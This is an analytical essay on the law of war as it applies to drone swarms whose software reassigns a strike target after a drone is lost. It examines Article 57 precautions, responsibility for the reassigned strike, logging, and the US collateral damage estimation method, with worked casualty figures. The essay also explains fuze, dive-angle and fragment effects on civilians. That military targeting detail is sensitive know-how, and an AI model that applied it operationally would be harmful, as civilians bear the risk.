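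By early September, over 70 governments had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 that Brazil had spoken for a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the conference, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

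According to Løvold, Russia and the United States worked to weaken the wording and ended up with a process in which either can veto a move to binding rules. Türkiye also opposes using the expert group's work as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the September text a sufficient foundation for negotiations even after the deletions.

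A treaty would not necessarily have settled the question about drone 2. States that agree on the need for human control can still disagree about whether one decision before launch is enough when the software later reassigns the strike to another drone.

The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more specific than that of most governments. Since 2021 it has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on use where civilians are present, and on the duration, area and scale of use, partly so that a person can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack. If the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon, an operator who considered just drone 1's strike has exercised that judgment and control over drone 2's strike only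 if both strikes belong to the same attack.

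## Whether the reassigned strike is a new attack in law, and who decided on it

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, most of an attacker's duties towards civilians apply to an "attack". If the three approved strikes make up one attack, the operator may already have fulfilled those duties for drone 2's strike on the radar. If drone 2's strike is a separate attack, someone has to fulfil them again.

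### Articles 49 and 57

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers understand this to mean combat action, according to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The definition sets no minimum or maximum size, so it fits both drone 2's dive on the radar and the whole raid on the radar, launcher and truck.

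Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) goes through each and argues that they are binding standards, not just encouragement to good practice.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Anyone conducting military operations | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects |
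| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | The same people | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | The same people | Refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage |
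| 57(2)(b) | Not specified | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive |
| 57(2)(c) | Not specified | Give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | Not specified | If several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least |

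By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye never signed. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, imposes largely the same duties on them. The ICRC matches the duties in Article 57 with Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law, including the duty to cancel in Rule 19. A state outside the treaty must still take precautions, though it can dispute the ICRC's wording of a particular rule.

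### The one-attack argument

A commander who wants approvals to carry over could argue as follows:

1. The duties to verify the target, choose the weapon with care and weigh the civilian harm attach to an attack.
2. The three strikes that the operator approved form one attack.
3. The software moves drone 2 to the radar during that attack.

So the operator's assessment before launch covers drone 2's strike.

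Premise 1 is true of everything in the table except the duty of constant care. That duty applies to military operations, which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting, and Quéguiner argues that it has independent legal force. The attacker therefore owes civilians constant care while the software redirects drone 2, however broadly or narrowly a lawyer defines the attack.

Several states' formal statements about the protocol, collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, give premise 2 some support. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom judge military advantage by the attack as a whole. Most contrast this with the advantage from "isolated or particular parts" of the attack. An attack that has parts can consist of several strikes, and launching three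 drones together against one air-defence battery is a good candidate for such an attack.

In all nine statements, however, the phrase applies only to military advantage. None of these states says that an attacker may verify targets, choose weapons or estimate civilian harm just once for the whole attack.

The reasoning must also extend to civilian harm. Suppose the military advantage of the whole raid could justify at most five civilian deaths, and the operator expects three deaths at each of three targets. If the operator compared each strike's three deaths with the advantage of the whole raid, every strike would pass, even though the raid would kill nine civilians. Article 57 requires comparing the harm expected from an attack with the advantage expected from the same attack, so both must be assessed over the same set of strikes.

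Counting the harm this way only slightly supports the argument that approval carries over. The operator weighed a total that included the harm from drone 1's strike on the radar. Drone 2's strike replaces that one, and the total may change if the warhead, timing or approach is different.

The advantage can change too. Quéguiner describes planners who decide to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an enemy army. A pilot might think one strike disproportionate because destroying a single bridge gains little, but the whole operation could be proportionate. If three drones attack three bridges and the enemy shoots one down with no other drone to replace it, the enemy army can cross by the remaining bridge. Destroying the other two then gains very little, while the people living beside them are in as much danger as before. A commander who must judge the attack as a whole could therefore be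 obliged to call off those two strikes, even though the software never changed them.

An attack must also have limits in time and scope. The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes vague gains to the wider war. A raid by three drones that lasts a few minutes can reasonably count as one attack. If six hours of circling over a valley also counted as one, an assessment made at dawn would cover a strike at noon.

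Premise 3 holds for the radar, because it was among the targets the operator assessed. The premise fails if drone 3 attacks the command vehicle, which no operator selected and nobody has verified as a target, even if the attack happens during the raid.

### Duties that continue after approval

Article 57 still applies after the operator has approved the raid, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises hold. Quéguiner, citing Jorge Urbina, writes that if time has passed since the planning, the attacker must update the information and check that the target has not changed. A late replacement for drone 1 can therefore require a new check even within a single attack.

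The duty to cancel or suspend can apply while a weapon is in the air. According to a NATO briefing in April 1999, during the air campaign against Yugoslavia, a pilot who had launched a weapon at an enemy radar noticed a church nearby, steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods. That month NATO also suspended its attacks on a convoy for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft checked the vehicles, and cancelled the attacks when it learned that some of the vehicles were civilian.

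Losing a drone doesn't trigger this duty by itself. If an identical drone arrives ten seconds later from the same side, nothing has become apparent that would require anyone to stop the strike. But the duty protects civilians only if someone can notice a problem and act on it.

Scholars disagree about how much to expect of the person who carries out an order. Quéguiner cites a commentary by Michael Bothe and colleagues for the view that only those who gave the orders in a coordinated operation would be criminally responsible for disproportionate harm, because individual pilots and tank drivers can't weigh the whole operation or stop to debate it. Quéguiner replies that the duty to cancel exists because planners make mistakes and circumstances change. In Quéguiner's view, a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the target bridge must at least hold fire until they can leave,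 or ask for the order to be confirmed.

Drone 2's software can abort under conditions that someone programmed, but only a person can have a legal duty. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the United Kingdom holds that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. France expects only normal precautions, based on the information available to the person who decides. If jamming has cut the link, the operator has the authority to stop drone 2 but cannot do so, and on the British reading nobody may then have a duty to stop it. Planners have to make up for this through their earlier duty to choose weapons with care, for instance by ruling out unrecallable drones for strikes near an occupied village.

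When the operator approved the raid, there was a drone for each of the three targets. After one drone is lost, the software has to leave a target out. Suppose two of the targets are radars of similar military value, one of them next to a clinic, and only one remaining drone can reach either. Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the radar that isn't next to the clinic. The operator had no reason to compare the radars while each had its own drone, and the textbook formula could pick either because it has no term for civilian harm.

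The choice of weapon and direction of attack also needs to be reconsidered. Quéguiner counts the angle of attack among the methods an attacker must choose with care. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river instead of on houses. Software that sends drone 2 from another direction could undo such a precaution without anyone intending it.

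Danielle Infeld, whom Quéguiner quotes, takes the narrower view that the law of war does not regulate which weapon an attacker must use against a particular target, as long as the attack is proportionate. On that view, swapping drone 1 for drone 2 matters only if the harm becomes excessive. Quéguiner's reading fits the treaty better, because the paragraph on weapons and methods requires an attacker to minimise civilian harm where feasible, even if the harm would not be excessive. That paragraph would add little if proportionality were the only test.

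### Whether a new check was feasible

Supporters of carry-over can reply that the treaty requires only what is feasible. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom all define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Germany adds that a decision must not be judged with hindsight. An operator with ten seconds and a jammed link can't study drone 2's warhead and route.

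This is a good defence of the operator, but it doesn't cover every duty. The word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods. It doesn't appear in the ban on launching an attack expected to cause excessive harm, or in the duty to cancel, though the British and French statements narrow that duty. If planners can foresee before launch that reassigned strikes will probably do excessive harm, a lack of time later doesn't excuse the launch.

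The more serious objection is that designers and buyers decide what will be feasible. An operator with a working link can check new pairings only if the software pauses between proposing them and carrying them out. An armed force that buys a system without this pause can plead that re-approval was impossible, even though its own choice of system made it so.

Existing law only partly prevents this. Quéguiner concludes that states do not have to buy the most precise weapons on the market, even if they can afford them, but must use such weapons when they own them and it is practically possible. By the same reasoning, a state would not have to buy a swarm with a confirmation step, but if its swarm had one, commanders would need a good reason to switch that step off.

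Critics of this rule on precision weapons argue that it discourages states from developing them. Quéguiner answers that armed forces will want precision anyway because of its military benefits. That answer is less convincing for a confirmation step. The operator might catch a mistake, but each pause for confirmation gives the gun crew more time to shoot down another drone, so commanders may prefer software without this step.

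Rules for targets that appear suddenly may offer a compromise. Quéguiner accepts that attackers sometimes have to assess these targets quickly, using criteria set beforehand, provided the procedure leaves room for practical precautions. Drone 2's strike is easier to assess in one respect, because the operator examined the radar in advance and only its assignment to drone 2 is new. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, estimates of civilian harm reportedly worked fairly well for planned targets and much less well for sudden ones, where bombing was often disproportionate, so the criteria for a quick check need to be thorough.

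### Who decided on drone 2's strike

Article 57 places its main duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. Three groups of people each determined part of drone 2's strike. The operator chose the radar as a target. The commander accepted a rule that lets surviving drones take over targets, and set or accepted the values used to rank those targets. The designers wrote the procedure that used those values to set drone 2's new course.

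How the swarm reaches decisions affects which of these people matters most. Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (July 2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes three ways a swarm can reach decisions. The last column of the table applies them to drone 2.

| How the swarm decides | Oktenli's example | Who decided on drone 2's strike |
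|---|---|---|
| The group attacks only when every drone in it has met its own targeting threshold | Small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war | The people who confirmed each drone's target, including the radar for drone 2, if anyone did |
| The operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets | Ukraine's growing use of coordinated swarms | Whoever set the group's goal and accepted its reassignment rule |
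| One lead drone coordinates and the others follow | Russian long-range strike packages | Whoever set the lead drone's parameters |

Oktenli finds responsibility relatively easy to trace when the group must wait until every member's threshold is met, because explicit human confirmations are recorded. But software can meet those thresholds too. If the group attacks as soon as each drone's camera gives a 90 per cent probability that it has found its target, the record may contain "confirmations" that no person made.

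Responsibility is harder to trace when an operation succeeds as long as enough drones get through, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the whole operation was lawful. A lead drone makes the decision easier to locate, but an enemy who deceives it also misleads all its followers. Oktenli would then ask whether the person who set the lead drone's parameters understood what the followers would do.

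According to the Lieber Institute article, designers settle these arrangements, including where a person exercises judgment, before the swarm flies. "A commander cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required," Oktenli writes. The legal review that Article 36 of the protocol requires for new weapons should therefore cover these design choices. Before the first flight, the reviewer should be able to identify where a person exercises judgment in each mode of operation.

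This demand is sensible, and for drone 2 the review would have to include the mode that follows a loss. But Oktenli goes too far in treating everything as fixed at the design stage. An hour before launch, a commander may still be able to switch on a confirmation prompt, change the target values or raise the penalty for changing pairings. The review has to cover the settings commanders may use, and the commander who picks one has made a decision of their own.

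Software updates cause a similar difficulty. If an update made a swarm change more pairings after a loss, the original legal review would not have covered that behaviour. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, recommends a new legal review when the model behind a targeting aid changes in service. It treats the need for such reviews as an open question among scholars, including Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland.

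In most cases, the commander who accepted the reassignment rule is the person who most plausibly decided on drone 2's strike. The designers knew nothing about this radar or the hut beside it, so it is hard to say that they planned the attack. The operator may have approved three pairings without knowing that the software could change them. The commander knew that drones might be lost and chose what should happen if they were. An operator who also knew the rule and launched anyway shares that decision.

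The law can hold several people responsible. Quéguiner writes that there are as many levels of liability as links in the chain of decisions. Intelligence staff, for example, answer for unreliable information, and commanders for bad decisions based on reliable information. Accountability for autonomous weapons is still difficult, according to Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose 2022 study Oktenli summarises. His reasons include the number of people involved and the difficulty commanders have in foreseeing what the system will do.

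A commander may also know little about how the software works. The Cove describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, which the officer neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. That officer at least sees a recommendation before the strike. A swarm that reassigns targets by itself after losing drone 1 does so without showing anyone a recommendation, so the commander has to understand the reassignment rule before launch.

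### What a record can prove

Investigators who want to know why drone 2 struck the radar will start with the swarm's records. According to the Lieber Institute article, a good record can show when the sensors agreed, what probability the software gave to an identification and why, how long each step took, and whether the result switched back and forth. Oktenli wants such records to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed after a strike.

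For a reassignment, the record should also contain when the software treated drone 1 as lost, the number of missed messages, the pairings before and after, and the values that produced them. It should show whether the software sent the new pairing to the operator and whether it received an answer. Investigators could then tell whether a rule worked as intended or a fault occurred.

A record can't establish that the swarm's information was true. An enemy who feeds the swarm slightly false data for weeks can leave records that are orderly, consistent and wrong. Oktenli therefore treats protecting the system's input data as a separate obligation. Jamming can have a similar effect on a small scale, if the record correctly lists missed messages from a drone that was still flying.

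Drone 2 is a one-way drone, so it destroys its own memory when it hits the radar. Its record survives only if it sent a copy to another drone or to the ground. Jamming makes both drone losses and failed transmissions more likely, so records may be missing most often for the strikes that had the least supervision.

A recorded button press also doesn't show what the operator meant to approve. The Cove proposes that an operator read out the AI's recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. This would give investigators better evidence of what the commander knew at the first approval. It wouldn't help with a reassignment that the software made without asking a person, unless the exchange had also covered what the drones would do after a loss.

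The law judges people on the information they had at the time, so what the operator's screen showed can matter more than a perfect reconstruction of events. If the screen still showed drone 1 on course, that would help the operator's defence, but it would also be evidence against whoever bought a system that kept its operator so badly informed.

### State responsibility and criminal liability

An injured state can hold the attacking state responsible without establishing who decided on drone 2's strike. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so if their strike broke Article 57, the state is responsible whether the mistake lay with the operator, the commander or the rule they used. In its statement in the Dutch Treaty Database, South Korea confirms that a party that violates the treaty must compensate the party it harmed.

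Article 57 requires verification and care, but it does not require a particular outcome. If the commander checked every possible pairing, kept a way to abort and had no reason to expect anyone in the hut, the deaths of people inside would not by themselves prove a violation.

Criminal liability depends on what a particular person knew and intended. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An operator who approved drone 1's strike and never learned of drone 2's would normally lack that knowledge, and a designer who wrote the software years earlier would be even less likely to have it.

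Commanders can also be criminally responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to act. The ICRC stresses that this is not strict liability and that commanders need only take steps within their power, although a commander who fails to stay informed can be held responsible. But the rule requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If the operator didn't commit one either, prosecutors would have to prove that the commander was directly guilty, by launching the swarm with the necessary knowledge and intent.

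Proving that a commander foresaw what the software would do may be almost impossible after the first bad reassignment and easier after the third. Suppose the records of two earlier raids show that the software kept replacing small warheads with large ones beside occupied houses and caused clearly excessive harm each time. A commander who has read those records and launches a third raid at a similar target, with the same settings, can no longer claim to be surprised by the same result.

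## What changes when another drone attacks: timing, approach and civilian harm

An operator who approves drone 1's strike on the radar relies on facts about the radar, the people near it, and the drone's route and warhead. Only some of those facts stay the same when drone 2 takes over. Suppose a farmyard with six people in it lies just west of the radar, and an empty field lies to the south. Drone 1 would have attacked from the north at 14:35, but drone 2 arrives from the east at 14:41.

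### Six minutes later

By 14:41 the crew may have driven the radar away, and another vehicle may have parked in the same spot. Another weapon may already have hit the radar. The crew may have surrendered, in which case it would be unlawful to attack them, although the radar could still be a lawful target. The farmyard may have filled with people or emptied.

A moving target is worse, because the area it could be in grows with the square of the delay. If the truck drives at 10 metres a second in an unknown direction, after one minute it is within 600 metres of its last known position, an area of 1.1 square kilometres. After six minutes the area is about 41 square kilometres. If there is one similar truck per 10 square kilometres, the first area contains 0.1 other trucks on average and the second contains four. This is a problem for a drone that received the truck's position from a lost drone,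 unless it has also kept the truck on camera the whole time.

The US military's instruction on estimating civilian harm, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), treats moving targets as riskier for similar reasons. It lists the weapon's flight time, the gap between clearance and launch, and the target's speed and manoeuvres among the causes of uncertainty. It also lets staff draw danger zones around the houses on the truck's likely route instead of around the truck, so a drone may hit the truck anywhere outside those zones. If staff size the zones for the largest warhead in the group, the zones still work when another drone takes over. But they don't help the drone find the right truck, and a footnote in the instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets.

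Losing a drone can also delay surviving drones' strikes on their original targets. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) describes a simulation in which four identical drones share 20 tasks in a square 2.5 kilometres wide. The simulation destroys one drone after 50 seconds, and the software inserts its two unfinished tasks into another drone's list, which changes the order of that drone's work. If the tasks were bombing runs, any strike after an inserted one would happen later than planned, even though the operator had approved that drone for that target. This matters only for reusable drones with several bombs, because one-way drones strike only once.

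### Old approvals and old evidence

Suppose the operator approved drone 1's strike at 14:30, using a picture taken at 14:20. When a drone hits the radar, the picture will be ten minutes older than the approval.

| What happens | Age of the approval at impact | Age of the latest picture at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 strikes at 14:35 as planned | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Drone 2 strikes at 14:41 without a new look | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
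| The operator approves again at 14:38 from the old picture, and drone 2 strikes at 14:41 | 3 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Drone 2's camera finds the radar again at 14:40, and drone 2 strikes at 14:41 | 11 minutes | 1 minute |

Asking the operator again renews the approval but does not update the picture. The age of the picture matters more than the age of the approval for judging whether the radar is still there and who is standing beside it. The age of the approval matters for other questions, such as whether the commander still wants the radar destroyed.

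The US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a recent example of a new decision based on old evidence. A preliminary military investigation found that US Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, traces the mistake to intelligence that did not reflect the separation of the school's site from the neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016. The strike came on the first day of the war, so the decision may have been recent, but the description of the site was about ten years out of date.

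The Minab school strike shows the risk of relying on prompts, although it did not involve a swarm or a reassignment. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the old data, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An operator with ten seconds to confirm drone 2's new target has even more reason to click through a warning. The full findings may add to this account, but in mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

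Bryant, a former special operations controller who called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that working with outdated imagery was common. But Bryant treated the first image as only a starting point. The next steps were to compare it with other intelligence, then check the target and nearby civilians in as close to real time as possible.

The Joint Chiefs' instruction sets one age limit for the imagery behind an estimate. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst has to tell the commander about the added risk. That limit may be sensible for buildings, which usually take time to build, but it is useless for counting people in a farmyard. The instruction also warns that estimates "are perishable", but it doesn't set how long they remain valid. A casualty estimate that staff have refined by watching people's daily routine is valid only while the target stays identified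 and the information on that routine stays current.

This last condition could matter a great deal after a loss. If drone 1 was watching the farmyard, the gun crew destroyed the source of the head count as well as the weapon. Drone 2 may reach the radar only a few minutes late, but nobody will have watched the yard in the meantime.

### Direction, dive angle and the camera's view

US weapons tests have shown that most of a warhead's lethal fragments fly into the half-circle ahead of the weapon. Drone 1, flying south, would have thrown most of them over the empty field, but Drone 2, flying west, throws most of them towards the farmyard. If Drone 2 overshoots, it also hits the yard, whereas Drone 1 would have hit the field.

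Under the US instruction, an analyst may recommend a direction of attack that points a precision-guided weapon away from the people or buildings at risk. The analyst should try to leave the attacker a window of at least 30 degrees. If a 30-degree window is centred on north and drone 2 is 3 kilometres east of the radar, the shortest arc to the edge of the window is 3.9 kilometres, which takes 2 minutes 11 seconds at 30 metres a second. The detour keeps misses away from the farmyard, but it gives the gun crew another two minutes to shoot and means the picture is older when the drone attacks.

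When enemy defences make the recommended direction of attack impractical, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give four options: ignore the recommendation, choose another weapon or setting, deal with the target by other means, or abort. The right choice depends on command policy, the rules of engagement and the sensitivity of the target. Software that sends drone 2 in from the east to avoid the guns in effect ignores the recommendation, perhaps without any record that there was one.

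The same height error makes a drone overshoot farther in a shallow dive than in a steep one. A drone that is 5 metres too high lands about 3 metres beyond the aim point in a 60-degree dive and about 14 metres beyond it in a 20-degree dive. A surviving drone that arrives low and fast to avoid gunfire could therefore endanger people who would have been safe from a steeper attack, even with the same warhead.

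Drone 2 also sees the scene from a different side. Drone 1's camera, facing the scene from the north, might have shown both the radar and the farmyard, but from the east a barn hides the yard. Programming the drones to abort when they see civilians protects people in the yard only if the camera can see it. Bad weather and poor light can also hide civilians from the camera. Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, put the Maven targeting software at about 60 per cent accuracy in identifying objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are probably out of date, but even better recognition software can't detect civilians hidden behind a barn.

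### Warhead, fuze and accuracy

A larger warhead harms people farther away. The fuze can matter as much, because it determines where the warhead explodes. With a delay fuze, the warhead explodes underground or inside a building, where earth or walls absorb most of the fragments, though the blast also throws debris from the crater. An air burst does less damage to buildings, but its fragments are more dangerous to people in the open. Switching from a delay fuze to an air burst could therefore endanger people in the farmyard while making those inside a nearby house safer.

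The accuracy of a strike depends on both the weapon and what it knows about the target. The US method combines two distances. One is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of weapons land (CE90), and the other is the radius within which the target's true position lies 90 per cent of the time (TLE90). The total is

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If drone 1 lands within 3 metres of its aim point and knows the radar's position to within 4 metres, its total error is 5 metres. Drone 2 may land just as accurately but have only an inherited position for the radar, good to within 15 metres, which is roughly the upper end of the error Scaleout's figures imply at a range of 300 metres. Its total error is then 15.3 metres. Two identical drones can therefore pose different risks, unless drone 2 sees the radar clearly and corrects its aim on the way in.

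### The published US method

The US instruction sets out how to turn these facts into an estimate commanders can use. The Joint Chiefs issued it in 2009 and revised it in 2012, and the latest public edition dates from 2015. Combatant commands now use a classified successor, 3160.01C, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, so current practice may differ in ways outsiders can't check.

The method starts with a "collateral effects radius", the distance at which a weapon's danger to civilians falls to a set threshold. At the first three levels, the threshold is a chance of less than 10 per cent that an unprotected person standing in the open suffers a serious wound. The radius includes an allowance for aiming and location errors. Analysts draw it around the target and look for civilians, houses and other protected objects inside. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can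 stop. Otherwise it is "high" and they go on to the next level, where they usually have to accept more restrictions on the weapon to reduce the danger.

How far the estimate still applies when a different drone attacks depends on the level at which the analyst stopped. The table assumes that the official tables include the drones' warheads.

| Level | What a "low" estimate allows | Does it hold if drone 2 replaces drone 1? |
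|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Nearly any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Yes, unless drone 2's warhead is one of the listed exceptions |
| 2. General analysis | Precision-guided weapons with a single warhead, or precision-guided cluster weapons | Yes, if drone 2 is a weapon of the kind the analyst checked |
| 3. Weapon analysis | A named warhead or one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delay fuze | Only if drone 2's warhead and fuze fit |
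| 4. Refined analysis | The same, but the warhead must normally burst underground or inside the target building | Only if drone 2 can do this too |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The weapon and fuze that the analyst examined, sometimes only by day or by night | Only if drone 2 matches them and attacks in the permitted hours |

For civilian harm, an isolated radar that passes at level 1 is therefore almost the ideal case for letting an approval carry over, because the analyst has already assumed nearly the worst weapon available. A radar beside a village, which reaches level 5, is close to the worst case, but the operator's screen could show "low" for both.

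At level 5 the analyst estimates the number of casualties in each building or open space within the radius:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1.0 for people outdoors. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building lies only within the outer half. The analyst calculates separate figures for day, night and special events such as market days, adds up the figures for the buildings and rounds up.

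Under the best plan in the earlier example, drone 3 takes over the attack on the launcher from drone 2. A one-storey workshop of 2,000 square feet stands near the launcher, with six people per 1,000 square feet by day and one by night. The outer half of drone 2's radius covers half of the workshop, so the estimate is 1 × 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 by day, rounded up to 2, and 0.25 by night, rounded up to 1. Drone 3 has a larger warhead, and its radius covers the whole workshop, with part of the building in the inner half. The estimate therefore rises to 2 × 6 × 1.0 = 12 by day and 2 by night.

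Under the 2015 edition, the analyst then compares these figures with a cut-off value in the rules of engagement. If the cut-off is five, drone 2 may attack the launcher at any hour, but the analyst has to mark drone 3's attack "Night attack only". If every figure is above the cut-off, the strike needs approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority. So if the software swaps two drones, the operator may no longer have the authority to approve the strike.

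The Pentagon removed the cut-off value for civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argues that having such a number at least forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. It would have been useful for swarms too, because software can check the expected casualties from a new pairing of drone and target against a number, but not against a commander's unwritten sense of how many are too many.

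The published method leaves out several things that matter after a reassignment, including malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and changes an operator makes to the delivery. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians, and explosions of ammunition or fuel near the target. Its error allowance uses a 90 per cent radius, so about one weapon in ten can land farther out. The estimate can therefore be the same for drone 1 and drone 2 even if one would land in a field when it missed and the other in a farmyard.

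Experts have also questioned how accurate the estimates are. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a 2010 study for the Joint Staff called for checking the method against real casualties, and that a 2018 follow-on study repeated the call. The Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes. Even so, if switching drones raises the estimate from 2 casualties to 3, the difference probably means little, but a rise from 2 to 12 deserves attention.

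When a target comes up at short notice, staff can produce a quick version called a field estimate, which a controller, forward observer or aircrew typically gives by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that creates more risk, and level 4 analysis is not normally allowed in it. An operator with ten seconds to consider drone 2's strike would be unlikely to get anything better. But if staff had estimated all nine possible pairings before launch, the operator would only have to check what had changed since then.

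### From 0.1 to 1.1 expected casualties

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how timing and approach combine. Real estimates are not calculated this way, partly because the US method has no separate term for where a miss lands.

Suppose drone 1's attack from the north carries 0.1 expected civilian casualties, all from the explosion at the radar, because its misses fall in the empty field. Drone 2's attack carries the same 0.1 from hitting the radar, but it also has a 10 per cent chance of missing and hitting the farmyard, where each of the six people would have a 50 per cent chance of harm. That adds 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.4 expected civilian casualties. Drone 2's chance of failing to destroy the radar is higher than 10 per cent (30 per cent in the earlier example) because it includes the chance of being shot down on the way.

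Suppose drone 2 is delayed until 14:55, when twenty people have gathered in the yard for a meal. A miss then adds 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1.0 expected casualties, and the total is 1.1. An approval capped at 0.5 expected casualties covers the strike at 14:41 but not the one at 14:55.

With these numbers, the cap allows up to eight people in the yard, since 0.1 + 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Expressing the cap as a headcount makes it easier to apply, because a camera can count people but can't measure expected casualties. But the limit depends heavily on accuracy. If drone 2 missed into the yard 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, six people would bring the total to 0.7, above the cap of 0.5.

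An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Drone 2 hits the yard in one late strike out of ten, and when it does, it harms ten people on average. A commander might accept 0.4 expected casualties from a small risk to one or two people, but refuse the same 0.4 when it includes a chance of killing a whole family.

Reassignment can also lower the expected harm. If drone 2 flies round to the north, its misses fall in the field again and expected casualties return to 0.1, even with twenty people in the yard. A delay helps if the farmworkers go home in the meantime. A surviving drone may have a smaller warhead or a better camera than the one it replaces. If the software drops a target, the strike on it no longer endangers anyone. If the approved strikes carried 0.1 expected casualties at the radar, 0.2 at the launcher and 0.4 at the truck, the raid's total was 0.7. If the truck is then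 dropped and the figure for the radar rises to 0.4, the total falls to 0.6, but people in the farmyard face more danger than the operator agreed to.

A smaller warhead can cause more casualties overall if it takes more attempts to destroy the target. Suppose drone 1's model causes 0.1 expected casualties per attack and destroys the radar 90 per cent of the time, while a model with a smaller warhead causes 0.05 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the commander keeps sending drones until the radar is destroyed, the larger model needs 1.1 attacks and causes 0.11 casualties on average, while the smaller one needs 3.3 attacks and causes 0.17. An approval for a single attack should cover the smaller warhead, but permission to continue until the radar is destroyed would need to be reviewed.

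### When the radar is worth less

The expected military advantage, the other side of the proportionality test, can change too. Perhaps the commander wanted the radar destroyed only because aircraft were due to fly past it at 14:40 on their way to bomb an ammunition depot. Drone 1 would have destroyed it at 14:35. Drone 2 can't arrive until 14:41, so the commander cancels the flight.

The strike by drone 2 is still expected to cause 0.4 casualties, which is below the cap of 0.5. But it no longer enables any further action, and the same harm might be excessive for such a small gain. Neither the cap nor a new collateral damage estimate would show this, because both account only for the harm and not for the military advantage. The US instruction leaves it to the commander to judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

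The software may also be using an outdated value for the radar. If the cancelled flight reduces that value from 10 to 2, sending drone 2 to the radar and drone 3 to the launcher is worth only 5.6, while leaving both drones on their original targets is worth 8.0. Software that still uses the old value would therefore reassign the drones, which makes the attack less useful and puts the farmyard at risk.

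The law counts only military advantage that is concrete and direct. Destroying the radar may meet that test if the next flight is an hour away and the enemy has no spare radar. The case is much weaker if no flight is planned, even though destroying the radar could help some later flight. The strength of the case therefore depends on plans that are available to headquarters but not to drone 2.

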